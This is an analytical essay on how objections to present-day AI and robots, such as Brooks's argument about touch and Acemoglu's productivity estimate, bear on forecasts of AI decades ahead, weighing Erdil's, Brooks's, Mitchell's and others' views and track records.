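# What objections to today's AI and robots tell us about AI decades from now

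## The question and the ideas it needs

Objections to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) several decades ahead often rest on the limits of today's machines. Roboticists, economists and AI researchers disagree about how much weight these objections deserve. For example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, however much money companies and investors spend on training them. Human dexterity relies on touch, and Brooks points out that engineers cannot record, store and replay touch as they can sound and images. A forecaster concerned with 2050 could answer that the robots of 2050 will not share the design of today's. Ege Erdil (2025) had already given that answer for AI in general in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research group Epoch AI. He argued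 that a forecaster looking more than a few years ahead should not anchor on what AI systems can do now, or even on how fast they are improving.

Brooks agrees that the designs will change. He expects that within fifteen years, the machines people call humanoids will include some that roll on wheels, have one to three arms, and carry sensors other than ordinary cameras. Today's models, he writes, will be "long gone and mostly conveniently forgotten". Yet he also calls it fantasy to think that humanoids will match people at manual work, at lower cost, "any time within decades". Both sides expect new designs, but they disagree about whether a forecaster can learn from the present design's faults how long a better one will take, or what it will still be unable to do. The general question is when, if ever, an objection to today's AI and robots should change a forecast about machines ten, twenty-five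 or fifty years from now.

### Objections and forecasts

A technical objection is a reasoned claim that an AI system or robot cannot do something because of how it is built, trained or equipped. For example, "Robots that learn from video are clumsy because video carries no information about force" is a technical objection, while "Robots are clumsy" is only an observation. The reason lets an engineer test the objection and see what sort of change would remove it.

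A long-range forecast concerns events ten or more years ahead. Many such forecasts are about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. That definition leaves out manual work, so evidence about robots bears on it only indirectly. Other forecasts also cover the physical world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate the arrival of "self-sufficient AI", which would have enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain itself and grow in number if every human died, so an objection about robot hands matters much more to that forecast.

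A technical objection becomes a long-range forecast only with a further premise about how long people will take to fix the fault or find a way round it. Brooks, for example, objects to a plan he attributes to the companies Tesla and Figure, which is to train robots from ordinary camera images alone. When a reader suggested that robots could use infrared, ultrasonic or other sensors in place of human-like touch, he replied that he had no argument against those solutions. His "decades" rest on his reading of the history of technology, which he set out a year later in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks 2026). He argued there that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump between different time scales. He estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take much longer. Someone could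 accept everything he says about cameras and still reject that estimate, or the other way round.

### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Forecasts also differ in subject. A capability forecast is about whether any machine will be able to do a task. A deployment forecast is about how many such machines people will use, and where. An economic forecast is about how output, wages or prices will change as a result.

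Decades can separate a narrow capability from its wide deployment and its effect on the economy. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. Almost forty years later, in August 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a number he describes as tiny next to the number of cars in the city. He generally allows twenty years or more for software to spread, longer for hardware, and over fifty years of continuous use at scale before a technology reshapes the world economy. These are one engineer's generalisations from cases he selected, and they may not hold for AI, but the distinction between capability, deployment and economic effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

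Some forecasts start at the far end of this chain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes that robots can do most manual tasks and estimates how quickly factories could make them. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd grants that today's robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler, and asks what would follow if their algorithms and hardware improved enough. He starts from roughly 10,000 humanoids a year at about $100,000 each, with costs falling 20 percent for every doubling of production. Ten doublings would multiply production by 1,024 and reduce the cost of each robot to about $11,000. An objection about touch doesn't affect this arithmetic, but it does bear on the assumption that robots will improve enough.

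Other objections apply only to deployment. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. Such a robot could have every ability a forecast predicted and still be useless to most employers. After somebody builds a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years before hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots are at work.

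Economic forecasts combine several of these judgements in one number. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years, and Erdil lays out the steps. Large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and act, could automate about 20 percent of US tasks, weighted by wages. Of those tasks, 23 percent would be worth automating at present costs, a share borrowed from research on computer vision. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). Automating them saves 30 percent of labour cost, and labour is half of total cost, so total cost falls by 15 percent. Productivity on these tasks therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.85, or 17.6 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 17.6 percent gives about 0.8 percent, close to the published figure.

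In this calculation, an objection about what LLMs can do affects the 20 percent, and an objection about cost affects the 23 percent. If later systems could do twice as many tasks and nothing else changed, the result would double. Erdil accepts the estimate as reasonable for a technology that is "LLMs, but better", but he objects that the 20 percent describes the systems of 2024, while the forecast runs to 2034.

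A forecast of AI deployment has to specify whether it means use somewhere or use nearly everywhere, because AI could have drastic effects before it spreads through the economy. In the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's effect on the wider world to be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra replies that she is more concerned with where the first drastic consequences appear than with when AI takes over the last job, since people who use AI for harm will not wait for regulators or cautious customers.

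### The scope of an objection

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats objections as a kind of prediction, because anyone who accepts one expects a different future. It puts all claims about problems with "some or all" approaches to AI, including claims that AI is impossible, into a single class. For a long-range forecast, the difference between "some" and "all" matters most. The scope of an objection is what it covers, and there are four cases to distinguish.

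The narrowest objection is that a particular program fails a particular test. One evening in the summer of 2026, a Waymo car left Brooks somewhere other than his house, although Waymo had promised in the app to take him there and he had spent over twenty minutes on the phone with customer support. An objection based on that ride applies only to one company's service, and the next software update might fix the problem.

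A wider claim is that this design family cannot do this. A design family is a group of systems that share a basic method, such as hand-written symbolic rules or large neural networks trained on text. The British research agency ARIA objects in this way to most robotics today, in which engineers build a body first and leave human operators or separately written algorithms to control it. ARIA wants engineers to integrate hardware closely with its control. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes a related argument that even with perfect simulations and the best possible learning algorithm, robots with present hardware could not do everything people can. If that is right, better software will not answer the objection, but a different body might.

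An even broader claim is that any design must solve this problem. One example from Armstrong and colleagues is the physicist David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. This would apply to symbolic programs, neural networks and whatever comes after them. AI would still be possible, but its arrival would depend on when somebody has the missing idea, which is hard to predict.

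The broadest claim is that no computer can do this. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that machines could never equal human minds. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a statement equivalent to "there is no proof of this statement", which the system cannot prove. Lucas held that a person can see that the statement is true and that a machine cannot. If he was right, no new computer design would remove this limit.

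Most of the dispute about today's objections is over which of these scopes each one has. A fault in one system may disappear within months. A fault in a design family lasts until people replace or extend that family. A problem for every design remains even after that, so the forecaster has to ask how long it will take to solve. A sound proof that no computer can do something would justify a forecast of "never", at least for computers.

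The touch objection can easily shift from a claim about one design family, robots that learn from camera images, to a claim about all designs. Brooks observes that people reach into bags they cannot see into and pull out the right object, and any machine that does the same needs some way to sense what it is holding. Oussama Khatib, who directs the Stanford Robotics Center, told Scientific American, in *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers*, that contact is the biggest challenge in robotics, and every robot that handles things has to deal with contact. The usual reply, which the interviewer Clara Collier puts to Cotra and Lee, is that robots may not need a copy of human touch. Self-driving cars use radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to make up for cameras inferior to the human eye, and a robot hand might combine a pressure sensor with infrared.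 On this view, every design must still sense contact somehow, but not necessarily in the way humans do.

People have misjudged the scope of objections to AI before. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of 1965, and Armstrong and colleagues find him remarkably accurate about the programs of his day, including their trouble with ambiguous language. He also suggested that progress towards intelligent machines would need something other than digital computers. He was wrong to extend a good objection to one family of designs to all digital machines, and he did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods.

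One rough test is whether a problem has persisted through earlier changes of design. Robot manipulation was already hard in 1961, when Heinrich Ernst's doctoral thesis at MIT described a computer-controlled hand that stacked blocks, and Brooks reports that every robotics researcher since has found it hard too. That is some reason to think the difficulty doesn't come from one method. But the test can mislead. LLMs became fluent in language without experience of the world beyond text, which researchers had long expected a machine to need.

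### How the leading design has changed since 1956

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, whose organisers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. From then until the 1980s, the leading approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Its best-known commercial products were expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists. Brooks recalls that these systems were supposed to let companies lay off their workers. Neural networks, which adjust numerical connections in response to examples, developed alongside symbolic AI. The first computational models of neurons date from 1943 and the type still in use from 1960, but deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, did not displace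 older methods of labelling images until 2012. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a network architecture that weighs the relations between the parts of a text, and LLMs developed from it. From 2024 developers also trained these models to reason at length before they answer and to act as agents that carry out tasks with software tools.

A design change happens when another design family replaces or substantially extends the leading one. The move from written rules to deep learning was a replacement, and it removed many objections to symbolic programs while raising new ones. Transformers and reasoning models are better described as extensions because they are still neural networks, so an objection to neural networks in general would apply to them too. Robotics has moved the same way. According to Epoch AI, foundation models, which learn from large and varied data before engineers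 adapt them to particular tasks, are now the default for robot manipulation. The winning idea of 2012 was already old, so the design that leads in 2050 may already exist in a laboratory, where it does not yet work very well. It may also be one that nobody has thought of.

### Four views

Erdil argues that we can infer little about AI decades from now from today's limits. He prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do the work in question. Brooks thinks present failures often reveal problems that will take decades to solve, and that the solutions will take decades more to become widespread products. Others use the present gaps to estimate timelines, with very different results. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Narayanan holds that some stages of development can't be usefully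 forecast, much as people in the 1760s might have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

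## The view that today's limits say little about AI decades from now

Erdil recommends extrapolation in many other fields, and for AI he thinks it often gives the best estimate of how quickly systems will improve at tasks they already do with some minimal competence. He objects to using it for tasks that AI cannot do at all, or does very badly. He would judge how hard those tasks are from the computation, training data and feedback they require, with the human brain as a guide. He also thinks most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it cannot yet perform. If he is right, a forecaster who starts from present abilities will miss most of AI's economic effect.

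### Extrapolating from a score near zero

Erdil's examples are remote office work and robotics. In March 2025 he knew of no good benchmarks for either. He expected AI systems to score very poorly on any such benchmark, and thought a straight line through their scores might not reach the maximum score for decades or even centuries. He considers that forecast unreasonable because benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to rise in straight lines.

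A forecast based on early test scores depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. Suppose AI systems solve 1 percent of the tasks in a test one year and 3 percent two years later. On a straight line, the score rises one point a year and reaches 90 percent after another 87 years. But scores may instead follow an S-shaped curve, which is slow at both ends and steep in the middle. In one simple version, the odds of success (tasks solved for each task failed) grow by a constant factor every year. Here the odds roughly triple in two years, from 1 in 99 to 3 in 97, and at that pace they reach 9 to 1, or 90 percent, after about ten more years. Both curves fit the first two scores. If the systems had scored zero both times, there would be no growth to extrapolate.

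### Forecasts that took one design for all of AI

As historical evidence, Erdil cites a series of writers who, in his view, described the AI of their day and assumed that later AI would be a better version of it.

The earliest is a passage in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), an influential estimate of which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, so computers will do best at problems with measurable criteria of success. Deep learning overturned the claim about rules, since nobody has to write or even understand the rules that a trained network follows. The claim about measurable success has held up better. Erdil accepts that clear criteria still matter, though for a different reason: they make it easier to improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which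 the model practises a task and is rewarded when it succeeds.

By the late 2010s, the leading systems were supervised learners, networks that learn from labeled examples. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described the recent advances in AI as advances in statistics, particularly in prediction. They inferred that AI would make prediction cheap and that people would start using prediction in surprising places. The field then switched to unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data. According to Erdil, this switch and the generative AI that followed overturned the economists' account.

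That verdict needs qualifying, because LLMs are literally prediction machines, trained to predict text. Agrawal and colleagues had described the mechanism well, but readers in 2018 could hardly have inferred from their description that a system trained to predict the next word would also write software and answer exam questions. So people can understand how a design works and still misjudge what it will be able to do. Technical objections are open to this mistake because they all rest on inferences from how a machine works to what it cannot do.

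Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the Google Brain team, drew similar conclusions from the same kind of system in a 2016 article for Harvard Business Review. He wrote that almost all of AI's recent progress was of one type, in which a system takes some input and quickly produces a simple response (quoted in Decision Management Community's *Andrew Ng*). Engineers who wanted a program to tag photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. Ng gave managers a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future (Harvard Business School Publishing edition, 2016).

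Erdil reprints Ng's table of what AI could do. It does not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities people noticed most by 2025. Erdil attributes these abilities to larger models and better algorithms. The comparison is a little unfair to Ng, who was explaining what companies could do with AI in 2016 and shortly afterwards, not forecasting 2025. Still, he was as well placed as anyone to describe the field, and little in his description suggested where it would be nine years later.

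### What Frey and Osborne also wrote

Taken alone, the passage about rules misrepresents Frey and Osborne's argument. They went on to say that computers were already moving beyond rule-based work, because machine learning could find patterns in large collections of data. They also cited an earlier objection that had failed. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replicate a driver's behaviour in a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

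Frey and Osborne had seen one objection fail, but they raised three others. They argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that didn't depend on perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They did not expect computers to overcome these three "bottlenecks" for a decade or two. On this basis, they estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk.

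In 2023, Frey and Osborne revisited their 2013 forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as at low risk of automation. By 2023, LLMs were writing essays and code, image generators were producing designs, and Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some vendors. Frey and Osborne still expected radical originality and face-to-face persuasion to remain human strengths, but they acknowledged that chatbots could do many things that had previously required social intelligence. Unstructured manual work had changed much less.

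The reasons they gave in 2013 may explain why some of the bottlenecks eased sooner than others. For creativity, they thought the main obstacle was stating human values clearly enough to encode them in a program. That was an obstacle because people wrote programs by hand. Developers of LLMs avoided much of it by having people rate a model's answers and training the model towards the answers they preferred, so nobody had to define what makes a joke good. For manipulation, they listed cluttered spaces, irregular objects, recovering from mistakes such as dropping something, and the lack of soft hands with a useful sense of touch. Any robot that works in a kitchen will meet those difficulties, whatever its software. The comparison rests on one forecast and three bottlenecks, so it is only suggestive. But it supports a narrower claim than Erdil's, namely that a limit tells us little about later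 AI when the reason for it depends on a feature of the current design.

Erdil's examples are also all forecasts that were too low. Frey and Osborne also erred in the other direction when they wrote in 2013 that truck driving would "soon be automated". In 2023 they found that companies had mostly deployed autonomous vehicles in structured settings such as harbours, mines and warehouses. Machine learning had overcome the objection about rules for driving, but that did not put driverless trucks on ordinary roads within the decade. Someone who learned only from Erdil's examples would correct for pessimism and might then expect too much progress.

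### Acemoglu's estimate

Erdil thinks Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024, this time with LLMs. Acemoglu combines the three inputs (the share of tasks exposed, the share of those worth automating, and the cost saving) in a slightly different way from Erdil's reconstruction. As Acemoglu (2025) explains in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of the paper, he uses a form of Hulten's theorem, a result by which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. With Erdil's rounded inputs, that gives:

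0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069, or 0.69 percent over ten years.

This is close to the ceiling of 0.71 percent in the abstract of the first draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A later version lowered the ceiling to 0.66 percent. The result is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, although Erdil calls it a gain in economic output. The effect on output is larger, because companies may also invest more. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Acemoglu's figures for the next decade, as of June 2026, were 0.55 percent for productivity and 1 to 1.5 percent for GDP. These corrections don't weaken Erdil's criticism, since even the largest figure is small for a decade.

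Every step of the calculation depends on present abilities. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 assessment of what LLMs could help with, the 23 percent depends on what automation cost at the time, and the saving comes from early experience with AI tools. Because the calculation multiplies these three inputs, changes in them compound. Suppose that by 2034 AI could do 40 percent of tasks, half of those were worth automating, and the saving was 30 percent. The product would be 6 percent, almost nine times the original result, although each input would have only about doubled. These values are made up, and Hulten's theorem is less accurate for large changes, but they show how much the result depends on assuming that AI's abilities stay as they were in 2023 and 2024.

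The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) updates Acemoglu's estimate by applying his framework to newer studies of which tasks AI suits and how much companies have saved by adopting it. But those studies still describe tools that already exist.

Frey and Osborne raise another problem with counting the tasks a machine can do, which is that people reorganise work to suit the machines they have. Cities replaced lamplighters by changing the lamps, not by building robots to carry ladders and climb lampposts. An economist who had checked which of the lamplighter's tasks a machine could perform would have concluded that nobody could automate the job. So a forecast based on present tasks can be too low even if the abilities of machines stay the same.

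Acemoglu has defended his estimate in two ways. In the paper he argued that it might be too high, because early studies of AI looked at tasks that are easy to learn, while much of the economy consists of harder ones. In those harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and a system has no objective measure of success to learn from. His 2026 reply bears more directly on Erdil's argument. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that he doubted it was near. In his view, current models cannot judge the mood of a group or connect ideas that are not obviously related.

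The early economic data do not settle the matter. Digital Today reported that Acemoglu's view had not changed much by May 2026, partly because studies had yet to find a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson read the US data for 2025 differently. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Both readings mostly concern the tools companies were using in 2025 and 2026, and Erdil had already accepted Acemoglu's number as reasonable for improved versions of those tools.

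Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a conditional forecast that AI will add less than one percent to productivity in ten years if nothing close to AGI arrives in that time. Erdil could agree with that. An unconditional forecast also needs an estimate of how likely a system close to AGI is by 2034, and the share of tasks that LLMs could handle in 2023 does not provide one.

### Erdil's case for long timelines

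A person can set aside today's limits and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Seven weeks after the first essay, Erdil argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that many of his colleagues expected it too soon. His median forecast for the full automation of remote work, meaning all the jobs that people can do from home, was about twenty years, and he put the chance of it happening within ten at around 30 percent.

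He reached these figures partly by extrapolating the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. Remote-capable jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for countries with fewer such jobs, and took the result, roughly $20 trillion, as the revenue that would accompany full automation. Companies had spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's processors in 2024, so spending would have to double between seven and eight times to reach that level. At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2032. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 1,000 quarters, or 250 years.

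Erdil considers the first figure too optimistic and the second far too pessimistic. He expects the growth rate to fall by around 30 percent with each doubling. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take about four. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

Erdil gives two more reasons to expect a long wait. First, he doubts that AI will soon automate its own research and then improve very quickly without many more chips, as some forecasters expect. He puts the chance of a tenfold acceleration of this kind within a decade at only about 10 percent, because he thinks AI research also needs experiments and data, and that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work. Second, he expects AI workers to be expensive at first. If the price of computation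 keeps falling as it has, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per second in twenty years, around ten times his estimate for all human brains together. He therefore considers twenty years a reasonable default estimate for when AI's work will become more economically important than people's.

The two essays are more compatible than they first appear. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, ten times the 4.6 percent of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation. A 30 percent chance of automating all of these jobs therefore adds about 14 percentage points to the expected share, three times Acemoglu's entire figure. So Erdil can think both that full automation will probably not arrive within ten years and that an estimate that leaves out the possibility is badly wrong.

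Erdil's March and April arguments are still in some tension. In March he warned against anchoring on AI's present abilities or on how fast they are changing, and in April he extrapolated from present revenue and the present cost of running AI agents. One could answer that revenue is different from abilities and can keep growing through a design change. But Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what they gain from it, and a building boom could raise it long before AI does anybody's job. The choice of trend also matters a great deal, since one gives 2032 and another gives 250 years. Erdil has replaced one contestable extrapolation with another, although he is open about the range.

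### Saying what will change

It is safe to predict that the design of AI and robots will change over twenty-five years, but that prediction could be used to defend a forecast of human-level AI in 2035 as easily as one in 2050 or 2100. Forecasters need to know what will change and why the change would remove the limit in question. For example, a prediction that robot hands will record contact and that robots will learn from the recordings would answer the objection about touch, while a prediction that robots will be different by 2050 would not. People can also check how far engineers have got with recording contact and learning from it.

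Acemoglu similarly challenges those who forecast very large gains. If their projections require something close to AGI, they have to argue that it will arrive. Erdil does so by comparing AI with the brain. He concludes that computing power and, for most tasks, data are already sufficient, and that AI still needs a better learning algorithm. He expects AI to master first the tasks for which it has plenty of data and evolution has given people no especially efficient method. He therefore considers scientific reasoning comparatively exposed, whereas the 2023 assessment behind Acemoglu's 20 percent treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard for LLMs. Erdil's prediction could turn out wrong, so his version of the claim is at least partly testable. However, he does not say what the better algorithm would be, so his argument gives much stronger support to the conclusion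 that today's limits can be overcome than to any date for overcoming them.

Sceptics' forecasts can also be hard to refute, because some apply only if there is no major breakthrough. In their 2023 paper, Frey and Osborne suggested that the upper bound for current LLMs might not be far above the models of the time. They argued that training data could hardly grow by orders of magnitude, and that it was not obvious that developers would devote much more computation to training. Developers then improved models in another way, by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and Erdil reproduces a chart of the jump in mathematical performance that followed. Frey and Osborne had not ruled this out, because they had limited several of their predictions to a world "without major leaps". Frey used the same condition when he told the Oxford Martin School that the bottlenecks of 2013 would continue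 to constrain automation "in the absence of major breakthroughs". Such a forecast is about as hard to refute as "the design will change", unless the forecaster also says what would count as a breakthrough and how likely one is.

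## The view that today's failures mark problems that take decades

Rodney Brooks's scepticism is easier to check than most because he attached dates to it. On 1 January 2018 he published dozens of predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to score them every New Year until 2050 (Brooks, 2018). A few give a year by which something will happen. Most give only a year it will happen "no earlier than", and some are marked "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. By 2018 he had worked on AI and robotics for 42 years, and he based his dates on how long earlier technologies had taken. In August 2026 he set out the reasoning behind them as four time scales.

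### The four time scales

The first is the ten to twenty years it takes to get from a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, which a single hard step can prolong. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives the example of backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network adjusts its connections to reduce its errors. Frank Rosenblatt wrote of "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 but did not know how to implement it, and other researchers worked out the details between about 1970 and 1982. Once a technique works in the laboratory, researchers often rush to work on it and make major refinements every six months or so. To anyone who arrives at that point, the whole field seems to move that fast.

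Hype, the second time scale, can build in less than a year. Brooks recalls that no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents in mid-2025. A year later, nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on buses were about agents. He lists blockchain, the metaverse and the Hyperloop (a plan to send passengers through tubes at hundreds of miles per hour) as ideas that became famous just as quickly and then faded.

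The third time scale in Brooks (2025) is for mass adoption, which he says takes twenty years or more, even for software. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, a free version called Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. The internet's addressing system has changed even more slowly. Engineers defined a replacement, IPv6, in 1996 because the old system was running out of addresses, yet Brooks notes that the old system still carried over half of all traffic in 2024. By his rules of thumb, IPv6 would have been universal by about 2010, so even he would have been much too optimistic in this case.

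The fourth stage is the fifty years or more before a technology reshapes the world economy. Brooks does not add the stages up, but if they follow one another, his lowest figures total eighty years from a new idea to a changed economy (10 + 20 + 50). Only the first stage matters directly for a forecast about capability. Many of his most quotable examples, including Linux and IPv6, concern the third stage, so they don't show how long a machine will remain unable to do something.

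### From a missing demonstration to a date

Brooks turns these durations into predictions by asking how much of the work has already been done. He called electric cars and reusable rockets "easy" in 2018 because engineers had decades of experience with most of their parts. For the Hyperloop, they would have to invent nearly everything, from capsule seals to a procedure for rescuing passengers stuck a hundred miles from a station. He considers a technology "a long, long way off" if physics allows it but nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, and still a long way off if it exists only as a prototype. He thinks a technology that people already use at scale, and that needs only gradual improvement, may arrive before too long if anyone wants it.

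In 2018, Brooks predicted that a robot able to carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2025 and deployed no earlier than 2028. In July 2026, he declared the deployment prediction safe eighteen months early, because he had seen no plausible demonstration and he expects deployment to come years after one (Brooks 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He reasons the same way about robots in cluttered homes.

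Brooks also has a rule about reliability, which he calls his third law of robotics. He holds that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more for each additional nine. A robot that performs a hundred tasks a day would fail about every ten days at 99.9 percent and every hundred days at 99.99 percent. He thinks real work requires four to six nines. Under this rule, robots first shown doing a task in 2030 would reach 99.9 percent in 2040 at the earliest, 99.99 percent in 2050 and 99.999 percent in 2060. That is far slower than the three years he allowed between demonstrating and deploying the parcel robot. The two rules don't contradict each other, because both give minimum times, but a forecaster using his method could get dates decades apart depending on which rule they picked.

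"No earlier than" predictions are also hard to get wrong by being too pessimistic. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never. By January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well and had been a little too optimistic overall. That record is strong evidence against the people who promised the same things sooner. He keeps a chart of the dates that car executives had announced by 2017 for self-driving cars, and every date that had passed by the start of 2025 was missed. But his record is much weaker evidence that the remaining problems need decades, because most of his predictions give no date by which something will have happened.

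He has also been surprised by how quickly a technology spread. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He says he did not foresee this growth of about 38 percent a year. The case fits his rule that technologies with a long history are easier, but it also suggests that he can't predict very precisely how quickly they will spread.

### The "next big thing"

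In the 2018 prediction that bears most on design change, Brooks wrote that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He said somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it. He now counts LLMs as that next big thing. The paper that introduced the transformer had come out in June 2017, six months before his prediction, and LLMs became the centre of public attention during 2023.

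Brooks writes that he "had no idea it would be LLMs" and that he was lucky with the date, since ChatGPT was already well known in December 2022. In a note he added to his table in January 2024, he admits that a year earlier, with ChatGPT already public, he still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He says he was forecasting the speed of research and of hype, and never claimed to know what researchers would come up with.

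How impressive is the date? Suppose that breakthroughs of this kind arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance that the first one after January 2018 falls within the five years from 2023 to 2027 is then:

e<sup>−5r</sup> − e<sup>−10r</sup>

This probability peaks at 25 percent when *r* is about 0.14, or one breakthrough every seven years. Somebody who knew nothing about AI and chose the same window would therefore have had at most a one in four chance of being right. Brooks was right, but one success at those odds is only mild evidence that anyone can forecast the timing of a design change.

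It is also doubtful whether LLMs are "beyond deep learning". They are deep neural networks, and Brooks himself stresses that they still use a model of the neuron that dates from 1960. A commenter on the original post, whom Brooks addressed as Yann and who was apparently the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, raised this problem. He agreed with almost everything in the post but wanted to replace "deep learning" with "supervised learning" throughout. He compared deep learning to the thermal engine in general, which outlived the steam engine. His version describes what happened rather better, because LLMs moved beyond training on labelled examples but are still deep networks. Brooks replied that he had meant that deep learning's hype bubble would burst and AI would get a new "poster child", not that deep learning would go away.

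On that reading the prediction came true, but it belongs to the second time scale, hype. The first is hard to apply to LLMs because the result depends on the starting date. Brooks starts in 1943, with the first computational models of neurons, and concludes that LLMs took sixty years to develop. Starting with the transformer paper gives less than six years. If LLMs are a late refinement of an old idea, they show how slowly ideas mature, but also that a refinement can remove limits that many people had attributed to the whole approach. If they are a new idea, it took much less than ten to twenty years to mature. In either case, a forecaster in 2017 could not have inferred from the lack of a demonstration that fluent conversation was a decade or two away.

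Forecasting only when a new design will arrive also leaves open which objections it will answer. Brooks had also predicted a conversational agent that could keep track of long-term context and would not fall into recognisable patterns, to be demonstrated no earlier than 2023 and deployed in 2025. LLMs supplied the varied conversation, but in January 2026 Brooks judged that they still lacked the memory and that he had been too optimistic. He suspects the whole prediction might have come true without LLMs, though with less fluent language. Someone who knew in 2018 that a new kind of system would arrive in 2023 still wouldn't have known that fluency would come before memory.

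He now expects researchers to try many replacements for today's artificial neurons, their connections and the way they learn, because the financial incentive is enormous. Training a new model costs billions of dollars, and a large one has hundreds of billions of adjustable weights, too many to store on a phone or a cheap robot. Even so, he predicts that by 2036 there will be several candidates but no clear winner, and he thinks the present methods will last much longer than that.

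### Why people misjudge the distance

Brooks bases his argument on how long advances have taken in the past. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) tries to explain why AI researchers so often expect them to come sooner. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a cycle of "AI springs", when breakthroughs bring confident predictions and funding, and "AI winters", when progress stalls and the funding disappears. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s, recovered with the expert systems of the early 1980s and collapsed again at the end of that decade. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

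Mitchell blames four mistaken assumptions. One is that any progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Another is that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, which is the mistake behind Moravec's paradox. A recent example she cites is Andrew Ng's rule about tasks that take less than a second of thought, because people are unaware of how much their brains do in that second.

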